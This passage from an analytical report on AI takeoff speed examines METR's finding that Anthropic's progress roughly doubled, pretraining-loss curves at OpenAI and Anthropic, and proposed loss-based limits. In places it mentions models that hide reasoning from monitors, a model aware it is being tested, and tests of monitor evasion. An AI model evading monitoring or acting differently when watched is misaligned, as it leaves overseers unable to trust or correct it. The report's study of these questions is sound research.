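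The predictions also benefited from some hindsight. Epoch AI separated reasoning models from the rest after seeing how well they had done, much as the Conference Board added credit conditions to its index after 2008. This hindsight weakens the case for this curve but not for acceleration, because several of the gradual curves also predicted well.

Those gradual curves matter for takeoff speed because an exponential or a hyperbola implies that progress will keep speeding up, whereas two straight lines imply that it sped up once and then settled at a new pace. Six-month predictions can hardly distinguish the two. If one index rises by a steady 16 points a year, and another starts at that pace but its annual rate increases by six points every year, they differ by 0.75 points after six months and 12 points after two years. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 154, with an interval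 from 151.5 to 158.4, so a gap of 0.75 would be too small to detect.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for a more recent change, using much better data. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training metrics, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse requests but gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and worked only from records and interviews. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models.

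The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It includes models the company never released, which METR could date by the day most Anthropic employees got access to them. METR compared the index's growth before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data with other modeling choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
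| Models from other developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment on well-specified tasks | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

Brinsa explains that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, which change the size of a point at different places on the scale. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so METR could not use the fit to choose among them. The choice of scale therefore matters at least as much as noise in the scores.

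In the main analysis, the AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times its earlier pace, which implies about 15 points a year before the break in October 2025. Cunningham and colleagues found that each doubling of effective compute added about 4.5 points to the ECI. If AECI points are the same size as ECI points, effective compute was growing about tenfold a year before the break and almost ninetyfold a year afterward. If points have become easier to gain near the top of the scale, the true acceleration is smaller.

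The estimate is probably lower with other developers' models included because Anthropic's models improved relatively slowly before late 2025, as METR acknowledged. That slow start makes their later pace look faster. If the best models from all companies have also been gaining 29 points a year recently, a ratio of 1.4 means that they had been gaining about 21 points a year before, compared with 15 for Anthropic's. The ratio of 1.4 is therefore the better guide to whether AI as a whole has sped up, while 1.9 better measures the change inside Anthropic.

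METR's overall judgment drew on evidence besides benchmarks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. The judgment applies to tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, so it could overstate progress on more open-ended work.

### What caused the change

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but its estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026 was tentative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence of how much AI had contributed and that Anthropic's staff disagreed. If progress had doubled in speed, an 80% share would mean that the pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old one. For late 2025, METR attributed a larger share of the acceleration to other causes.

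The interviews offer some support for both kinds of cause. One researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, which put people off some experiments, and that staff now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks by themselves, so METR was mostly describing an early stage of the feedback loop, in which AI helps people do research.

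Readers cannot check much of this reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa quotes METR as admitting that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify.

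METR's forecast has the same problem. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most relevant findings for takeoff speed, because a bottleneck in experiments or training time could stop the feedback loop. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. Outsiders have good reason to believe in a substantial acceleration if they trust METR, but they cannot rule out a very small one from the AECI alone.

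### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it only if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR and Anthropic have disagreed for months about how close the company is to meeting it.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument in a February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of employees. METR criticized the survey's sample size and the wording of its questions, and noted that it is generally hard to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

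Anthropic's next risk report, in August, acknowledged more acceleration. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that the company added to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite. That version's central estimate was a speedup of just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97 and said that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

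In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

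Part of the dispute is about the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic once sustained a pace 20% above that average, progress at twice the average would be only 1.67 times the policy's baseline. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR measured progress on well-specified tasks.

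Other parts of the wording favor Cotra. It requires only that Anthropic expect a doubled pace and that AI be a plausible cause. Even if Tadepalli is right that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after accounting for extra experiment compute, AI could still be a plausible cause. METR's evidence gives a central estimate of about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3, so it is roughly as likely as not that the pace has doubled. That is too uncertain to support a confident claim that Anthropic has or hasn't crossed the threshold.

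### What forecasters had expected

Some well-informed forecasters had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he had also thought it very unlikely that AI helped Anthropic's staff as much as working four times as fast at everything would.

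Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's report surprised so many people. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document describing the model's abilities and risks. In the card for a Claude Haiku model, it put the speedup at about 1.7. Anyone who had followed these publications should have had to revise their estimate only slightly to reach 1.9.

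How badly Greenblatt's forecast failed depends on the analysis. The forecast is well below METR's main estimate and at the edge of the range METR would find unsurprising. But if progress actually became 1.4 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by about a third, close to the top of his range. A forecast of acceleration needs to specify an index, a baseline and a date, or its author and critics can choose different numbers afterward.

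### The same speedup, arriving later

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's report with a different explanation. When reasoning models appeared in 2024, progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed. Separating the ECI results by company shows that this acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled.

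nostalgebraist argues that if AI's help with research had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, one might expect the frontier to be moving at four times its original speed. But each company's pace has doubled only once. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic may instead have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did.

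This explanation accounts for the lower estimate of 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. It is also compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can move a larger share of its compute into reinforcement learning without increasing the total faster. The timing fits less well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. The break would therefore have to come from the scale of reinforcement learning rather than its introduction.

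METR agrees that causes other than AI were important in late 2025, but it thinks they mostly don't explain the faster pace a year later. Its reasons are redacted. One researcher quoted in the assessment favored a factor other than AI, but Anthropic also redacted what that factor was.

### One large jump

Anthropic's Mythos models are larger and more capable than its Opus models. The first, Claude Mythos Preview, scored far above the trend in spring 2026. A single leap can look like a faster trend if few models follow it. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a step up and that the pace otherwise stayed the same.

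If capabilities had jumped with no lasting acceleration, METR's estimate should fall as more models come out. Suppose the AECI had kept rising by 15 points a year and Mythos had added an extra 7.5 points six months after October 2025. The average pace since October 2025 would have been twice the old pace at that point, 1.5 times after one year and 1.25 times after two years. METR's estimate instead rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added recent internal models, which is good evidence against a jump alone.

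A jump plus a smaller acceleration fits better. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways, using the largest family of models available at each time. With a jump at Mythos, the later trend was 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when the new trend started ten weeks after Mythos became available, to give researchers time to benefit from it.

In these versions, the Mythos trend rises by 27 to 29 points a year after the jump, almost the same as in METR's main analysis. Dividing that rate by 1.63 or 1.69 gives an earlier pace of about 17 points a year, compared with METR's 15. So allowing for a jump mainly changes the estimate of Anthropic's earlier pace.

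Without Mythos, and with Sonnet models included only where no matching Opus model existed, the later trend rose by 34.8 points a year. Opus cannot keep improving at that rate if Mythos improves more slowly, because it would soon overtake the larger family. dprkay suspects that Opus was partly catching up through distillation, or learning from the outputs of Mythos. Unless Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 with much less compute, better algorithms also do not easily explain why Mythos Preview was so much better, since Opus 4.7 should have benefited from them too.

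dprkay's tentative conclusion is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate. This would fit METR's account of the causes better than a constant doubling since October 2025. If other factors caused most of the initial speedup and AI caused 80% of it a year later, either the pace increased as AI's contribution grew, or the other factors faded at just the right rate to keep the line straight. An increasing pace is the simpler possibility, and it would be more worrying. But dprkay also warns that the margins of error are large enough for the apparent pattern to be noise.

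### Better preparation for tests

The AECI could also have risen faster because Anthropic got better at training models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. In that case, the index might have risen faster than the models' usefulness for research. METR acknowledged that such overfitting might have raised its estimate. Benchmark designers could also distort the trend, because they respond to each generation of models by creating tests at the edge of its ability. dprkay suggests that this may make capability scores tend toward straight lines, which would hide a gradual acceleration.

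Measures that training for benchmarks cannot affect offer a partial check on capability scores. One is pretraining loss, which does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss at OpenAI began falling faster in early 2026, so test preparation cannot fully explain recent progress across the industry, though it could still partly explain progress at Anthropic. METR saw internal training metrics at Anthropic that would help settle the question, but most of them are not public.

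### What should happen next

The explanations make different predictions for the year after October 2026.

| Explanation | Growth in the AECI over the year | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| One-time jump with Mythos | Back to about 15 to 17 points | Another jump only with another large increase in model size |
| Late arrival of large-scale reasoning training | About 29 points at first, then less | No second acceleration at OpenAI |
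| Better preparation for tests | Could stay near 29 points | Slower gains on unfamiliar tests and real research tasks |
| AI speeding up AI research, with its help growing quickly | More than 29 points | Acceleration at other companies with strong internal models |

Gains from reasoning training should eventually run out because its share of the compute cannot keep growing. dprkay thinks that share is already very high and may be impossible to double again. If Anthropic's pace drops in 2027 while its models keep getting better at research, that would favor nostalgebraist's explanation over METR's.

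A steady 29 points would be harder to interpret. Reasoning training could produce it for a while, but so could AI whose help with research grows just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The difference matters for takeoff speed because, in the second case, a modest improvement in the AI could lead to sustained acceleration. Telling the two apart would require evidence from inside the companies, such as how a team's progress changes when it loses access to its best model.

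The index could test the jump explanation fairly quickly. If the AECI grew by 15 points a year, it would be seven points below the current trend after six months, and a few models should be enough to reveal a gap that large. A continuing acceleration would take longer to confirm. If the pace rose evenly from 29 points a year to 43.5 over twelve months, the index would be only 1.8 points above the current trend after six months and 7.3 points above it after a year. In Cotra's naive extrapolation, superintelligence also arrives within about a year.

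More frequent scores would make a change in trend detectable sooner, and Anthropic already scores models that it never releases. Averaging the scores of four models halves the random error if their errors are independent. The improvement would be smaller in practice because models that take the same benchmarks share some errors. More scores also would not correct a scale whose points change in size.

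## How well base models predict text

During pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, across an enormous body of text. Its loss on text outside its training data shows how well it predicts. Companies can measure this pretraining loss before they prepare the model for tests.

AI companies usually keep secret how well their base models predict text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published loss figures for the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that the many methods of modern AI mostly use intelligence that comes from one simple process, learning to predict text.

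### From probabilities to loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester looks up the one it gave to "chocolate." The tester does this for each token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. The average is the log-perplexity. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25%, then

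log-perplexity = −(ln 0.80 + ln 0.50 + ln 0.25) / 3 = 0.77

A perfect predictor would score 0. A score of 0.77 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.77, or about 2.2, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Small differences in loss add up over a long text. On OpenAI's test code, GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of both companies' figures. The typical probability of the correct token is therefore 40% for GPT-4o and 47% for Astra. Over 100 tokens, Astra assigns the actual code a probability about 1.6 million times as high as GPT-4o does. Loss also measures how well a model can compress text, because predictable text takes fewer bits to store. The same code would take up about 16% less space with Astra's predictions than with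 GPT-4o's.

### What each further fall costs

Loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and model size, as the podcast CoRecursive illustrates with charts from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The lead author of that paper was Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic. For compute, the law has the form

loss = (constant / compute)^a

The 2020 paper put the exponent, a, at about 0.05 for efficient use of compute. Doubling compute then lowers the loss by 3.4%, a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Better algorithms have the same effect as extra compute, so the law can also apply to effective compute.

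The loss cannot fall to zero, because text contains details that nobody could predict, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable. Later versions of the law therefore add a floor. The next table shows how much effective compute must grow each year for the loss to fall in a straight line from 1.00. One column uses an exponent of 0.05 and no floor. The other uses a hypothetical floor of 0.50 and an exponent of 0.1 for the part of the loss above it.

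| Year | Loss | Growth in effective compute, no floor | Growth with a floor of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 2 | 0.90 | 2.9-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.1-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3.4-fold | 4.7-fold |

If effective compute grew at a steady exponential rate, the curve would gradually flatten. A straight line requires the growth rate to rise, so that each thousandfold increase in effective compute comes sooner than the last. That already meets Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's definition of accelerating progress, and a line that bends downward implies even more acceleration.

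### The bend in OpenAI's curve

The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since February 2026. Pachocki's data cover 13 models, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had held out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

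The factor of seven is so large partly because earlier progress was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and that the new improvement started with GPT-5.3. METR's two lines together give an average fall of about 0.047 a year from late 2022 to November 2026, and the recent pace is a little over three times that.

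Some of the bend could come from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, partly because recent models train with more focus on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general improvement. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artifact but points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.90 per token becomes 1.00 even though the model predicts the code equally well. If the curve doesn't correct for the change, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was, but the change could not produce the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

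Evidence from other models makes Ord's objection less serious. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, using only text newer than anything the models had trained on. Losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, and his main result did not depend on which one he used. This does not rule out an effect specific to OpenAI's small sample of its own code.

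### A backlog, more compute or AI's help

The most worrying explanation for the fall is the software feedback loop, in which AI helps researchers find better ways to train base models. A jump in training compute could also have caused it, but then the fall could continue only as long as OpenAI could keep enlarging its training runs.

*gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) argues for a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then did a few larger runs on chips that had become available in the meantime. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra,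 which is long enough for even the largest training runs, since those take three or four months by outside estimates. gw considers this explanation the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it.

A rough calculation supports gw's explanation. Under the 2020 scaling law, lowering the loss from the 0.902 of OpenAI's o3 to Astra's 0.761 would take about thirty times as much effective compute. If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, two years of improvements supply a factor of nine, and training compute has to grow only a little more than threefold. Neither increase is implausible, but the thirtyfold figure could be well off because the exponent for OpenAI's code may be quite different from 0.05.

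The timing also counts against AI as the main cause of the bend. Much of the research behind a base model released in February or March must have been done in 2025, when METR thinks AI explained less of the acceleration at Anthropic than other causes did. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, as early as 2027. The backlog is therefore the best explanation of why the line bent when it did. It explains less about why the loss was still falling quickly in the autumn, when AI's help may have mattered more.

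Four kinds of data would help to separate these explanations:

- **Training compute for each model.** Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lay on the curve that earlier models had followed, extra compute would explain the whole fall.
- **Small models trained with old and new methods.** Giving each method the same compute and data would show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms.
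- **The history of each improvement.** If most of the methods in Spud dated from 2024, they were a backlog. OpenAI could also record whether people or AI had proposed them and carried out the experiments.
- **The next few base models.** A backlog runs out, so the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used it up. If AI's contribution is growing, the loss should keep falling quickly even without faster growth in compute.

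OpenAI has published one later data point, which METR left out of its fit. An unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732, which is 0.029 below Astra's. On METR's steeper line, loss falls that far in about ten weeks. However, OpenAI dated Astra by its release and the unreleased model by its evaluation, so the two dates don't show how much time separated the base models.

### Anthropic's curve

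Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, responded on December 4 by publishing the company's own curve. It uses a different test set, so its values are not comparable with OpenAI's. The table gives the losses listed by 机器之心, with AECI scores where available. The dates also come from 机器之心, except the one for Fable 5.2, which 机器之心 says launched in September but Anthropic announced in November.

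| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
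| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the internal model of November, it fell by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. But from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, the latest released model, announced in November, it fell by only 0.022 a year, which is hardly any acceleration. Including internal models makes recent progress look faster because Anthropic dates them before release, whereas the early models are dated at release. Using only released models makes recent progress look slower if Anthropic now waits longer before releasing its best work.

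METR's interpretation falls between these two. Techkoll reports that METR wrote, in an update to its analysis, that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's curve was relatively flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits the backlog explanation, because a company that had not neglected pretraining would have less to catch up on.

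More training compute does not obviously explain the recent growth in capability at Anthropic either. According to 机器之心, Kaplan and his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. Kaplan attributes most of the growth to better algorithms. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data all use it.

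### Equal loss, unequal ability

Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet both have a loss of 0.279, yet their AECI scores differ by more than ten points. A second version of 3.5 Sonnet, often called 3.6, came out between them and had the same loss and a score of 132.9. Kaplan found even larger differences among OpenAI's models.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
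| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came largely from reinforcement learning, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is much less capable, because it did not get the same training in reasoning.

Loss therefore did not help anticipate the acceleration of 2024. nostalgebraist traces that acceleration to OpenAI, the company whose loss was nearly flat, so someone following only pretraining would have concluded that it had stalled. OpenAI's loss still changed little in 2025, while its best score on the ECI rose further, from 147.1 with o3 in April to 155.1 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December, by Epoch AI's estimates.

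The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall several times as fast but neither the ECI nor the MCI, the index that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, showed a break. Three of them proposed an explanation in a METR research note on December 5. According to Techkoll, they suggest that models differ both in how well the base model predicts text and in how effectively the finished model uses additional output tokens, for instance to reason for longer. Progress in using tokens can raise benchmark scores even if the loss barely changes, and the balance between the two has shifted among OpenAI's models over time.

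This could hide a break in the trend. In a hypothetical case, better prediction adds 2 points to an index in 2025 and better use of tokens adds 12, while in 2026 better prediction adds 9 and better use of tokens adds 5. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, even though the loss would show prediction improving much faster in 2026.

METR describes its notes as unfinished work with less review than its reports, and this one offers only a possible explanation, though a testable one. The ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so a bend should be easier to see on questions that models must answer immediately. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, already provides some evidence for the link, finding that lower loss in the base model improves reasoning without written steps. Running one test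 of such reasoning on all 13 base models, each with the same small amount of further training, would show whether this ability also began to improve faster in early 2026.

If the explanation is right, the index kept a steady pace because faster pretraining progress happened to offset slower gains from longer reasoning, so the steadiness is less reassuring than it looks. The index would speed up if reasoning gains recovered while the loss kept falling, and slow down if OpenAI used up its backlog before finding another source of improvement.

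### How much warning loss gives

A company knows a base model's loss months before the public can use the finished model, because reinforcement learning and safety tests come in between. Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August 2026, and in November it announced Fable 5.2, which had almost the same loss. The company can get some warning even earlier by training small models and extrapolating the scaling law to the planned run. Kaplan says loss can help forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

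That is a lead over a product release, not over an acceleration in capability. Loss also doesn't capture all progress, and Ivanov's study gives an idea of how much it misses. The study covered 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the improvement did not depend on better text prediction.

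Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies. Open models can also learn from the outputs of stronger closed ones, which may inflate the improvement he finds at a fixed loss. Even so, a forecaster who knows both a model's loss and how companies currently train finished models can predict its ability fairly well. The forecast fails when the later stages of training change, as happened in 2024.

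By the standards used for recession indicators, loss has missed one acceleration and given one signal. The signal came in 2026, and the capability indices have not yet shown a break since. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 adds little evidence, because a gap in the published loss values for Anthropic between February 2025 and April 2026 makes it impossible to tell whether loss moved first. Loss is therefore a leading indicator of a model's release, but it has not yet been proven to be one for takeoff speed. It is still useful as a separate measure of one input to progress. An accelerating fall in loss at constant training compute, after a company has used up any backlog, would be stronger evidence of a feedback loop than a similar acceleration in benchmark scores.

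### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki wants to use loss to control the pace of AI as well as to measure it. Under his proposal, as Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior.

Loss is useful for this purpose because it summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number, saturates more slowly than benchmarks and can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet. A company can also measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage that may carry risks of its own. OpenAI's main worry about lower loss is that models able to reason without writing down their steps will be harder to monitor.

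Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. A limit set between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. It would also leave companies free to improve models after pretraining. If Ivanov's result carried over to them, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and companies would presumably put more effort into the remaining methods in response. Ivanov notes that halving the pace might still be better than doing nothing, and might even be the right amount of slowing.

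A limit would also give companies near it a reason to want a high measured loss, whereas companies have so far wanted a low one. Goodhart's law would apply unusually strongly, because a company could raise its measured loss with almost no harm to itself. 机器之心 lists several methods that Kaplan thinks could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. A company could change how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) near the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text drift away from what the model has learned. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Making a model look worse on the ECI is harder, since the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

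Kaplan also worries that a cap would push companies toward smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, scores for misaligned behavior fell as the base models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested. He concedes that better base models can hide more of their reasoning, but expects the models that monitor them to improve too.

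He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. They could also protect the loss measurement by choosing secret test text and finishing every model's pretraining in the same way.

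Even a limit that nobody tries to evade would make the curve harder to interpret. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If the loss of Anthropic's models stops falling for a while in early 2027, forecasters will have to account for that delay before concluding that the company's researchers have run out of improvements.

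## How much AI speeds up AI research

Benchmark scores, time horizons and pretraining loss describe models, but the software feedback loop depends on how much those models help people build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show this and that only evidence from inside AI companies can. Companies now publish some of that evidence. The weakest evidence is the amount of code AI writes or computing power it uses, and the strongest is a measured change in the pace of progress.

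### When only one step gets faster

Suppose a team needs 100 hours to get from an idea to a result, and AI then speeds up the coding.

| Step | Hours without AI | Coding ten times as fast | Coding instant | Coding ten times as fast, twice as much to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and designing the experiment | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Writing code | 40 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reviewing code | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
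| Waiting for chips and running the experiment | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Interpreting the results | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 60 | 74 |
| Overall speedup | – | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.35 |

A tenfold gain in coding makes the whole project only 1.56 times as fast, and even instant coding could not double its speed. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p / s)

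Here p is the share of time that a step originally took, and s is how many times faster it has become. The last column shows what happens if faster coding also gives people more code to check. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

The formula can underestimate the speedup because it assumes that the team keeps doing the same work in the same order. If code takes much less time to write, researchers can choose projects that need a lot of it, or prepare the next experiment while the current one runs. How much this helps depends on how easily code can replace the other parts of research, which nobody can tell from coding speed alone.

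### Code and computing power

By mid-2026 Claude was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization GovAI, cites a figure of 50% for new code at Google.

These shares are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a programmer still writes 100 lines a day by hand and now has AI write another 900. AI's share is 90%, and the programmer produces ten times as much code. But if the extra lines are for charts and tools the programmer would otherwise have skipped, and each is worth a tenth of a handwritten line, the value of the code has risen only 1.9-fold. For the same reason, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. The share also cannot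 exceed 100%, so it will stop rising while AI's effect on research may still be growing.

Spending on internal agents is somewhat better evidence, because the company could have used the computing power for something else. The hundredfold growth that OpenAI reported in the share of its research compute going to AI coding is very fast, but the share could have risen from 0.05% to 5% or from 0.5% to 50%. Spending also doesn't measure how much useful work the agents do. Researchers may give agents a hundred times as much work because the agents have become cheap to use, even if most of the extra work is barely worth doing.

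*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests a more informative division of spending. A company could compare the compute it gives to experiments designed mainly by people with the compute it gives to those designed mainly by AI. The ratio would show how far its managers trust AI's research judgment, the part of the work that AI has been slowest to take over.

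### What staff report

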